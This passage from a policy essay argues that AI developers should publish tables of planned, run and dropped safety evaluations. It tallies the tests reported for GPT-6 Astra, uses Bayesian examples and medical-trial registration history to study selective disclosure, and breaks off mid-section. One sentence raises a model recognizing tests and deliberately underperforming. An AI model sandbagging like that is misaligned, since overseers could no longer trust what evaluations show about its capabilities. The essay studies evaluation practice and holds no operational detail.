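OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides the outline of a plan for Astra. It tracks three risk domains (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines a High and a more dangerous Critical capability level for each. The Astra report contains no list of planned tests, so the rows here come from the tests OpenAI reports, the tests it says it has just retired, and the dangers it names without listing a test.

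The tables leave out the columns for planned version and planned amount because every entry in them would be "cannot be determined". OpenAI ran the tests itself unless the row names someone else.

The biological and chemical domain has 17 rows. Where OpenAI gives two scores for one test, the table lists the higher one, except for the last of the four design tests, where a lower score is better.

| Evaluation | Level | Amount | Status | Result or reason |
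|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 322 questions | Run | 63.11%; threshold 31% |
| ProtocolQA, on published lab protocols | High | 108 questions | Run | 45.37%; threshold 54% |
| Practical know-how | High | 60 questions | Run | 90%; threshold 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished protocols | High | 156 questions | Run | 63.46%; threshold 36.4% |
| Laboratory uplift studies | High | Cannot be determined | Run on an earlier model | OpenAI calls them "previous" studies |
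| Red teaming of biological abilities | High | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | OpenAI mentions it but gives no results |
| Any test of chemical abilities | High | None listed | Cannot be determined | OpenAI gives priority to biology |
| Design of virus shells for gene therapy | Critical | 1,100 sequences | Run | 0.528; threshold 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on the SHP2 protein | Critical | 411 mutations, about half of them held back for the test | Run | 0.40; threshold 0.60 |
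| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 3 viruses, 35 animal proteins | Run | 0.45; threshold 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Critical | 30 days of data | Run | 12.58; threshold 9.40 (lower is better) |
| Protein binding (retiring) | Critical | 43 targets | Run | 0.0%; threshold 30% |
| DNA design (retiring) | Critical | 550 tasks | Run | 11.27%; threshold 90% |
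| Creative ideation | Critical | None listed | Cannot be determined | Named as a bottleneck, with no test |
| Operational assistance | Critical | None listed | Cannot be determined | Named as a bottleneck, with no test |
| Laboratory automation | Critical | None listed | Cannot be determined | Named as a bottleneck, with no test |
| SecureBio's seven capability tests | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Used pre-release checkpoints, which may or may not match the released one |

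The three rows on ideation, operations and automation come from OpenAI's threat model. After a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, OpenAI named five bottlenecks for someone trying to create a novel biological threat: creative ideation, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. Its six Critical-level tests all cover novel design, and its four High-level tests cover laboratory assistance, at least for novices. No test on its list covers the other three bottlenecks.

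OpenAI may have been working on those gaps already. The GPT-6.2 report, published eleven weeks later, includes EUREKA-Bench, which Turner quotes as a measure of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. It also includes an exercise by Sequitur Research on how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. OpenAI calls both exploratory. A coverage table in September would have shown if OpenAI had planned either of them for Astra and run out of time. If OpenAI thought of them only afterwards, the table would have had rows for them only if it followed the rule about dangers without tests.

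The chemical row is less worrying than it looks. OpenAI concentrates on biological threats because it thinks they are potentially more severe, and it uses those results as indicators for the whole category. It also treats Astra as High for both biological and chemical risk, so a novice-level chemical test could not have raised the rating, though a Critical-level test could have in principle.

The cyber domain has 12 rows. OpenAI rated Astra Critical here, the first time any of its models has reached that level.

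| Evaluation | Level | Amount | Status | Result or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Critical | 41 flaws, 5 attempts each | Run | 100% |
| ExploitBench, internal version with newer flaws | Critical | Cannot be determined | Run | Far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SEC-bench Pro | Critical | 183 flaws | Run | Scored with a repaired grader |
| ExploitGym | Critical | 869 challenges | Run | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol |
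| SRE-Bench, on reverse engineering | Critical | 262 programs, 4 attempts each | Run | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Critical | 22 challenges | Run | 10 solved |
| Attack on a real browser | Critical | 41 hours | Run | Working attack |
| Attack on a real operating system | Critical | Up to 12 hours | Run | Working attack |
| Three test suites by the security lab Irregular | Critical | 226, 10 and 22 challenges | Run | 86, 9 and 20 solved |
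| Capture the Flag | High | None | Dropped | Saturated |
| CVE-Bench | High | None | Dropped | Saturated |
| VulnLMP | Cannot be determined | None | Dropped | Replaced |

Some of these results need an explanation as well as a status. OpenAI suspects that the 100% on ExploitBench is inflated because Astra had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built the version with newer flaws. In the browser test, Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. If OpenAI had stopped after the first attack, the row would have been marked *run* even though the target was easier than planned.

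The AI self-improvement domain has five rows, all *run*.

| Evaluation | Level | Amount | Status | Result or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging of OpenAI's own research | High | 41 bugs | Run | 78.05%; below the threshold |
| KernelGen, on code for OpenAI's own hardware | High | Cannot be determined | Run | Strong |
| NanoGPT, on training a small model quickly | High | Cannot be determined | Run | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol |
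| PostTrainBench Lite | High | 12 combinations, 5 hours each | Run | In a chart |
| MLE-Bench Revised, on machine learning contests | High | 72 problems | Run | In a chart |

### Why a single percentage misleads

The table below counts the rows by status.

| Domain | Run | Partly run | Run on an earlier model | Dropped | Cannot be determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 17 |
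| Cyber | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| AI self-improvement | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 24 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 34 |

The zero under *partly run* means little without a plan to compare with.

The share of evaluations that OpenAI ran depends heavily on how the rows are counted. Counting every row gives 24 of 34, or 71%. Leaving out the six rows whose status outsiders can't determine gives 24 of 28, or 86%, and also leaving out the tests that OpenAI retired on purpose gives 24 of 25, or 96%. Counting only tests with a published score would always give 100%. Splitting the outside evaluators' suites into separate rows, seven for SecureBio and three for Irregular, lowers the original 71% to 62%, or 26 of 42, for exactly the same testing.

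A fixed counting rule would solve that problem, but some rows would still matter far more than others, which is a bigger problem.

If OpenAI had run only two of its nine completed cyber tests, the attacks on the real browser and the real operating system, the count would have fallen from 24 to 17 and the percentage from 71% to 50%. OpenAI would probably still have rated Astra Critical, because those two attacks come closest to the Critical definition, which describes finding unknown flaws in hardened systems and exploiting them without human help. The other seven tests could not have raised the rating, since Critical is the highest level.

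Suppose instead that OpenAI had run one extra test, of creative ideation in biology. The percentage would rise by only three points, to 74%, compared with the 21-point fall for seven tests that probably didn't matter. But a bad result on the extra test could have moved Astra towards Critical in biology, where OpenAI is still deciding which extra safeguards it would need.

A perfect coverage score can also mislead. Self-improvement is the only domain with 100%, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was below High. Eleven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High. The coverage score was accurate, but it didn't measure how close Astra was to the High threshold.

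Averaging within each domain would help a little, because a large number of hacking benchmarks could no longer hide a gap in biology. Weights would help more in theory, but somebody would have to decide how many hacking benchmarks equal one laboratory trial with novices, and the developer would have an obvious interest in how that was decided.

It is simpler to publish the counts for each domain and a list of the rows that could have changed the release decision but have no confirmed result for the released model. The effect column makes this list easy to extract. For Astra, the list would have at most seven entries, all biological or chemical. One would be the laboratory uplift studies, because OpenAI rates Astra High in biology as a precaution and says that further studies of this kind may lead it to change that rating. The list would not include the three hacking tests that OpenAI dropped,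 because Astra already had the highest cyber rating.

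## What does a reader gain from a list of tests that were not run?

A list of the tests a developer skipped mostly helps readers interpret the results it did publish. Two reassuring scores are good evidence if the developer ran only those two tests, but much weaker evidence if it ran five and chose which two to publish. The published results can look the same in both cases.

Invented numbers can show the size of the difference. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Heron 2 can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer has five tests for this capability. Each test detects the capability 60% of the time if Heron 2 has it, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. The tests' errors are independent. Each test therefore comes back clean, with no alarm, 40% of the time when the capability is present and 95% of the time when it is absent.

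Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Each clean result multiplies the odds by 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. Five clean results lower the odds to 0.25 × 0.42⁵, or about 0.0033, which is a chance of about 0.3%. Two lower them to 0.25 × 0.42², or about 0.044, which is a chance of about 4%.

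Now suppose the developer ran all five tests and reported only the two most reassuring results. It can report two clean results whenever at least two of the five come out clean. This happens almost every time if Heron 2 lacks the capability, but 66% of the time if Heron 2 has it. The two results therefore multiply the odds that Heron 2 has the capability by about 0.66, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 14%.

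| What the developer did | What it published | Chance that Heron 2 has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ran five tests, all clean | Five clean results | 0.3% |
| Chose two tests in advance and ran only those | Two clean results | 4% |
| Ran five tests and picked the two most reassuring | Two clean results | 14% |

One result from a test the developer committed to beforehand is stronger evidence than two results picked from five, and would bring the chance down to about 9.5%.

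A reader who sees two clean results, and thinks it equally likely that the developer picked them from a larger set or ran nothing else, should put the chance at about 10%. So a developer that ran only two tests gets less credit than it deserves, because readers have to allow for it having run more.

A coverage table would remove much of this doubt. If it lists the other three tests as dropped for reasons unrelated to the results, the two clean scores still count in full as evidence, and the chance is 4%. If it lists all five tests as run but gives only two scores, the reader knows that three scores were left out. How worrying that is depends on how the developer chooses which scores to print. If the developer always prints exactly two, the chance is 14%. If the developer prints every clean score, the three missing ones must all be alarms, and the chance is 99%.

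The reason for dropping a test matters because a developer could abandon it after the first few attempts looked bad. A complete table therefore shows whether anyone had seen results before the test was dropped.

### How much is one clean result worth?

The example gives all five tests the same power, but real tests differ widely in power. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result can shift belief when a developer gives a model a fixed set of prompts and none produces harmful output. Kaur uses a benchmark of 520 prompts to compare two models, one of which produces harmful output half as often as the other.

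If the worrying rate is one prompt in 100, a clean result multiplies the odds by about 0.07, which would lower the estimate of the reader of the Heron 2 report from 20% to about 2%. If the rate is one in 1,000, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77 and lowers the estimate to 16%. At one in 100,000, the result changes almost nothing. Even five clean benchmarks of this size, all testing for a harm that occurs at a rate of one in 1,000, would lower the estimate only to about 6%.

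A skilled red team can distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones much better than a fixed benchmark can. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If such a campaign found no harmful output, a reader who had put the chance that the model is dangerous at 20% would lower it to under 3%. The reader therefore loses more evidence when a developer drops a campaign like this than when it drops several small benchmarks, and can tell which happened only if the list gives the names and sizes of the missing tests.

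The assumption that the tests fail independently is also generous, because something could spoil all five at once, such as weak elicitation or a model that recognizes tests and deliberately does badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable Heron 2 would pass every test for such a reason. Five clean results would then leave the chance that it is capable at 3.4% instead of 0.3%. A complete list of tests would not help a reader notice a shared fault.

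### Why silence ought to give bad news away

One argument from economics is that readers shouldn't need a list, because if companies with good news always publish it, readers can assume that a company that publishes nothing has bad news.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who knows several facts about a product and wants the buyer to buy as much as possible. The salesman can withhold any fact but can't lie, either because the buyer can check what he says or because the law forbids it. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer, and notes that Sanford Grossman had already made essentially the same argument.

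The salesman can always show the buyer everything, so he never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, and if his opinion is never too low, it can't ever be too high either.

Milgrom points out that this depends heavily on the buyer being able to verify both the individual facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know." A model report contains no such statement. A coverage table comes close to one because it accounts for every planned test, but readers would still have to trust the developer's list of those tests.

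Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. This resembles the case of the developer that prints two results out of five. The buyer can allow correctly for the hidden facts because he knows how many facts there are in total. The next table shows how the Heron 2 example changes with the total number of results. The reader sees two clean results in every case.

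| Tests the developer ran | Chance that Heron 2 has the capability, if the developer picked the two most reassuring |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 20% |

With 20 tests to choose from, a developer can nearly always find two clean results, so a reader learns almost nothing from them. A careful reader who knows the number of tests can correct for this selection without seeing the missing scores, but otherwise has to guess between 4% and 20%.

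### When readers can't tell whether a result exists

Milgrom suggests studying a seller who may or may not have more to reveal, but leaves that work to others. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price without harming the business. One of Dye's answers is that investors can't be sure a manager has the information, so a manager who keeps quiet about bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news.

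The same thing can happen with a single safety test. Suppose the test has the detection and false-alarm rates from the Heron 2 example, and the developer would publish a clean result but not an alarm. If the reader sees nothing about the test, what they can infer depends on how likely they think it is that the developer ran it.

| Reader's estimate that the developer ran the test | Chance of the capability, given silence |
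|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 10% | 21% |

If readers are certain that the developer ran the test, hiding an alarm gains it nothing, because silence and a published alarm both put the chance at 75%, and Milgrom's argument works. If readers think there is only a 50% chance that it ran the test, hiding the alarm keeps their estimate at 28%, so the developer has a strong reason to stay quiet. This also hurts a developer that never ran the test, because its silence raises readers' estimate from 20% to 28%.

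The status column of a coverage table would tell the reader whether a test was run, so they wouldn't have to guess. A test marked *dropped* leaves the chance of a bad result at 20%. If a test is marked *run* but has no score, the reader should assume the worst unless an attestation supports the developer's reason for withholding it. An honest table therefore makes it harder to benefit from hiding a bad result, even if it doesn't force anyone to publish one.

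### Do people read silence correctly?

This assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from a gap. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the other player, the receiver, or stays silent. The sender can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high.

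In theory, every sender with a number above 1 would end up showing it. If all senders stayed silent, the receiver's best guess would be the average, 3, so senders with a 4 or 5 would do better by showing their number. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so senders with a 3 would show theirs too. The remaining numbers, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so senders with a 2 would also show theirs. Only senders with a 1 would stay silent, and receivers would know that silence meant a 1.

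The players did not reach that point. Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. How much they hid depended closely on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders gained by hiding more than the theory predicts.

This happened in a game where the receiver always knew that the sender had a number. Readers of model reports are in a harder position because they often don't know that a result exists, and they get almost no feedback, since developers rarely reveal later what they left out. But regulators and professional researchers have more practice and more at stake than people playing a short game for small payments, so they may be better at interpreting omissions.

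Model reports also cover several risk domains, and a developer might be open about one and silent about another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a laboratory experiment in which senders revealed more unfavorable information when they had two attributes to disclose instead of one. They did so because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a sender who disclosed only one of the two, but the receivers did not become more skeptical. If readers of model reports behave the same way, a long chapter on cyberattacks won't make them more suspicious about a missing biology test. A row marked *dropped* would at least draw their attention to the gap.

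*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the example of two results from five. Senders chose which pieces of verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool. The results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions and suggested that selection was a more important distortion than concealment. For model reports, this would mean that a well-chosen set of results is a greater risk to readers than an obviously empty section.

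### What happened when medicine listed its trials

Nobody has tried coverage tables with AI developers, so there is no direct evidence about what they would change, but medicine has had something similar for decades.

A drug company seeking US approval must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyze the data, then report the results according to that plan. FDA staff use the registrations to compile a table of all the studies. Doctors who relied on medical journals generally saw only published trials.

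*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the trials published in journals. The researchers found 74 trials in the FDA's files, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each one.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
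|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every journal article would have found that 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, were positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 to be positive, or 51%. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so the gap didn't come from journals turning away small studies.

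If doctors had seen a bare list of all 74 trials and had pessimistically counted the 23 unpublished ones as failures, they would have put the success rate at 48 of 74, or 65%. That would have closed about two-thirds of the gap between 94% and 51%. Most of the remaining error comes from the 11 trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable but the journals presented as positive. To catch those, doctors would also have needed each trial's original plan, which named the result the researchers would use to judge success.

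The rows and statuses of a coverage table would have fixed most of the problem, and the rest would have required columns for the planned amount and the decisive result.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journal editors had rejected them. AI developers publish their own reports, so journal editors can't be the reason something is missing.

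Journals reported antidepressant trials more accurately after registration requirements came in during 2005 and a 2007 law required companies to report trial results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. Among trials that the FDA judged negative, the share that journals reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%. The amount by which journals overstated the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations.

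That still left about half the negative trials missing or misdescribed. One of the four drugs, vilazodone, is a real example of the Heron 2 problem. The FDA's files contain seven trials of it, two positive and five negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals. The researchers also list a public registry number for both published trials but for none of the other five. Anyone who relied on the journals would have seen only two trials, both successful.

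Twelve older antidepressants and four newer ones are a small sample. Other things also changed between the two groups, including trial size, which roughly tripled. Larger trials are harder to ignore, which could explain some of the improvement.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

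Around 2000, researchers began registering these trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, where they had to name their main outcome in advance. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, compared with none of the earlier 30. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier researchers had more freedom to measure many outcomes and then feature whichever one came out well.

The later group provides some support for this. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48–56%) might have reported success, depending on whether the twelve include the two that succeeded on their registered main outcome. That is close to the 57% before 2000.

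But this is a before-and-after comparison, and Kaplan and Irvin say it can't establish the cause. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a few other explanations. For example, about 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later trials weren't comparing treatments with active alternatives more often. They could not rule out better general heart care, which leaves less room for a new drug to help, or the institute's much closer involvement in designing the later trials.

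The study also provides little evidence about missing trials, because Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials, which researchers nearly always publish. The change was in how far researchers could redefine success after seeing the data. In a coverage table, the closest equivalent to a limit on redefining success is the column for the result that would have changed the release decision. The evidence suggests that this column may matter at least as much as the list of tests.

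### Changing the plan after registering it

Registration doesn't stop researchers from departing from their plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against the plan the researchers had filed before the trial began. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting guideline that lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose the change. The team counted any disclosed change as correct.

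Of the 67 trials, 58 had undisclosed discrepancies. Researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues then wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter sent to them, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish those it accepted. The *New England Journal* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

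These discrepancies don't prove that anyone was hiding bad news, because the team chose not to judge motives or ask whether the changes made the treatments look better. But they show that a filed plan achieves little if nobody compares it with the results. The comparison took between one and seven hours per trial, and a full pre-trial protocol was public for only 29 of the 67 trials.

A coverage table would make this comparison much quicker, because the planned amount and the amount done are in neighbouring columns. A reader wouldn't have to search a registry, find the right version of the protocol and match its wording to the article. The developer could still fill in the columns wrongly, but it would have to misstate the plan rather than omit it.

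### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Listing omitted tests on release day is more valuable for AI models than for drugs, because AI models and their tests change every few months, while a drug trial from ten years ago still applies to the pill on sale today. In the COMPare project, half of the published correction letters took 99 days or longer to appear. A correction to the GPT-6 Astra report that took that long would have come out after the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A registry that outsiders check a year later would therefore be less valuable for AI than for drugs.

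Rerunning an AI test is also much cheaper than rerunning a clinical trial. Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that another version of an experiment can take seconds and cost pennies, and that unreported versions leave no visible trace. A drug company can't quietly run 20 trials and publish the best two, because each one needs hundreds of patients, but a developer could easily try 20 versions of a benchmark. The Heron 2 reader should learn nothing from two clean results that could have been picked from that many. A table with a row for each planned test would not reveal the extra versions unless the developer also recorded them.

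AI developers and drug companies also have different incentives. A drug company usually needs a positive result, and a careless trial makes one less likely because noise tends to hide real effects. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find nothing, and careless testing makes that outcome more likely. The developer could therefore list every test, run each one in full and publish every score, and still mislead readers by putting little effort into elicitation. Medicine's experience with missing trials offers little guidance here, because drug companies have rarely had a reason to want their trials to fail.

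The developers with the most detailed reports don't always behave like the one in the Heron 2 example, though. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes several alarming scores. High scores on hacking or science tests can also attract customers, which gives companies a motive to publish some results that would alarm a safety reader. For these companies, the 14% figure is probably too pessimistic, and a list of skipped tests might mostly confirm that the published results deserve the weight readers already give them.

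## What does a coverage table cost the developer?

Listing a test takes a few minutes of staff time, while running it can cost from a few dollars to several hundred thousand. A coverage table requires only the listing, so a developer could drop half of its planned tests and still publish a complete table.

### Writing the rows

No developer publishes a full coverage table yet, so any estimate of the work is a guess. If a developer planned 40 tests, a few more than the 34 rows that outsiders can piece together for GPT-6 Astra, and needed 20 minutes to draft and check each row, the table would take about 13 hours. That allows an average of 100 seconds for each of a row's twelve cells, which is more than enough to enter a test's name but barely enough to explain why the developer dropped it.

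Some rows will take longer, especially where the developer reuses an earlier model's result and has to justify doing so. Lawyers and security staff will also want to read everything before it is published. Here is a less optimistic estimate.

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary rows | 20 minutes each | 10 |
| 10 rows with carried-over results | 1 hour each | 10 |
| Legal review of 40 rows | 10 minutes each | 6.7 |
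| Security review of 40 rows | 10 minutes each | 6.7 |
| Total | | About 33 |

If an hour of staff time costs $250, the table costs about $8,300, or $25,000 if the work takes three times as long. Reporting test results properly takes more work. STREAM has 28 criteria, even though McCaslin and colleagues wanted to avoid needless burden, so a developer with ten biology benchmarks could have up to 280 items to document.

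Later tables should take less work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and with so little time between releases, a developer could copy most rows and change the numbers. Software could also fill in the checkpoint and the number of attempts from the test logs, leaving people to write the reasons.

The estimate assumes that the developer already has a plan to copy from. Writing one would probably take more work than the table, but a developer should have most of a plan anyway. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that the international network of government AI institutes had agreed that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and should refer to it in their reports. That specification would fill one of the table's twelve columns.

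### Running the tests

Published prices for running benchmarks vary widely. Most of the figures below come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which collects costs from many projects. The LAB-Bench figure is the cost of the accidental GPT-5.2 Pro run described earlier.

| Test | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, on general assistant tasks | One agent through all the tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
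| RE-Bench, on AI research engineering | One pass through 7 tasks, computing only | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench, on machine learning contests | One attempt at each of 75 contests | About $5,500 |
| LAB-Bench, on biology research skills | An accidental run on GPT-5.2 Pro | $6,000 |
| PaperBench, on replicating research papers | One agent through 20 papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 |

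Most of these prices are for a single run, and results from a single run are noisy. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, and eight runs of PaperBench would cost about $76,000. A developer that plans eight runs but does only one without saying so saves seven-eighths of the cost, which is why the table needs separate columns for the amount planned and the amount done.

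Money still doesn't explain many gaps at the largest companies. The $320,000 covers nine models, or about $36,000 each. Hugging Face puts the training cost of a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so testing one this way would cost less than 0.1% as much as training it.

The cost of running missing tests can vary widely. Heron 2 missed 15 hacking exercises, which comes to 150 attempts at 10 per exercise. The leaderboard's 21,730 attempts cost an average of $1.84 each, and at that price the missing ones would cost $276. Hard cyber tests need far more computation, though. The UK AI Security Institute capped some of its attempts at 100 million tokens. At the price of Claude Opus 4.1, an older and expensive model that costs customers $15 per million input tokens, an attempt that reached the cap could cost $1,500, and 150 of them $225,000. That is an upper-end figure, because models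 reread the same text many times, usually at a discount, and a developer running its own model doesn't pay list prices.

Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better test. On GAIA, one agent using OpenAI's o3 cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the tasks right, while another agent cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. The amount columns should count attempts and hours, because a dollar figure could make a badly built test look thorough.

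### Tests that need people

Hugging Face's list has no prices for expert red teaming or trials with volunteers, but descriptions of recent trials show what a developer would be paying for.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned at the start. The researchers needed adults who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and were free for the whole study. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Everyone had biosafety training, online and in person, and a four-hour introduction to using language models. The introduction alone adds up to 612 hours across all participants. If each participant then worked for 100 hours at $25 an hour (both invented figures), total pay would be about $380,000, before the cost of laboratory space, materials and supervisors.

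Trials on computers are cheaper and safer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people across eight benchmarks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects like English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, typically did one long task each.

Red teaming falls somewhere in between. Ten specialists working for two days at $300 an hour would cost $48,000, though the rate is again a guess. Specialists in dangerous viruses may be hard to hire at any price.

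Calendar time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. A developer would see its own results sooner, but GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and few trials could be finished in that time. Most accurate tables would therefore list human trials as run on an earlier model or dropped.

By the estimate above, writing a row for a skipped trial takes 20 minutes if the trial was dropped and an hour if an earlier result was reused. The developer presumably worries that a regulator or customer will see the gap and ask for the trial. That pressure could lead the developer to spend $380,000 on running it. It also gives developers a reason to plan fewer tests. But outsiders could ask for the trial even without a table, and a developer with a good reason for skipping it would already have that reason written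 down.

### Which tests to keep when there isn't enough money

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes advice published by France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). INESIA advises evaluators to first settle what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests to find out quickly whether there is any sign of a problem that deserves a closer look, and be clear about the limits of the work when they report it.

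Heron 2's developer could apply this to its unfinished hacking exercises and novice trial. The 50 attempts at the five hardest exercises come first, because success on any of those exercises would have delayed the release. That holds whether or not the developer also runs the other ten exercises, if it missed those too. The novice trial is more expensive, so before repeating it, the developer could ask a dozen novices to plan the same laboratory work on paper with Heron 2 and its new search tool. If they do much better than Heron 1's novices did, the full trial is worth paying for. If they don't, the developer can mark the trial as run on an earlier model and cite the small study, with a warning that a study of a dozen people could miss a moderate effect.

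Light tests work better for some abilities than others. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the cost of question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order. For agents, which take many steps to finish a task, the best savings are a factor of 2 to 3.5. No general shortcut exists for tests in which the model has to train another model. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Romero, Orallo and colleagues, 2026) describes work by OpenAI showing that records of past conversations can often replace simulated environments.

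Ranking models is easier than deciding whether one of them is dangerous. A shortened benchmark could correctly rank Heron 2 above Heron 1 and still be too imprecise to show which side of a threshold Heron 2 is on.

A developer that had answered the French questions would already have filled in the column on how a test affects the release decision.

### Evidence that specialists find it too much

The best evidence that developers would resist comes from Evals Consensus, a project to find out which evaluation practices specialists agree on. It uses the Delphi method, in which participants answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. In 2026, 121 participants in four groups considered 32 proposed practices over two rounds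 and agreed on 27. The project published its guidance in June, with a public statement that people and organisations around the world signed.

One of the practices that won no agreement was a summary containing reporting commitments made before testing. Participants reportedly thought it too burdensome.

This counts against coverage tables, since half of the twelve columns are commitments of roughly that kind. Only five of the 32 practices failed, so participants were not rejecting practices indiscriminately. The result is also a little awkward because Evals Consensus set out its own method in advance, in what the February digest calls "functionally a pre-registered protocol".

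It's less clear how well the result applies to frontier developers. The guidance is for anyone who evaluates AI, including university groups with two researchers and no administrator, who may reasonably see any extra document as a burden. Participants also gave opinions about effort and didn't have to time themselves. If the estimate of 13 to 33 hours is even roughly right, the paperwork is little work for a company that publishes reports of more than 200 pages. Participants may instead have been thinking of the burden of sticking to what they wrote, or explaining in public why they didn't. That burden is unavoidable for a coverage table, because a commitment the developer could revise silently would be worthless to readers.

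### Would a list of tests help attackers?

Some details of dangerous-capability tests are dangerous to publish. A set of questions about making a virus more transmissible could help someone learn how to do it, and a description of which prompts got round a model's safeguards could help others get round them too.

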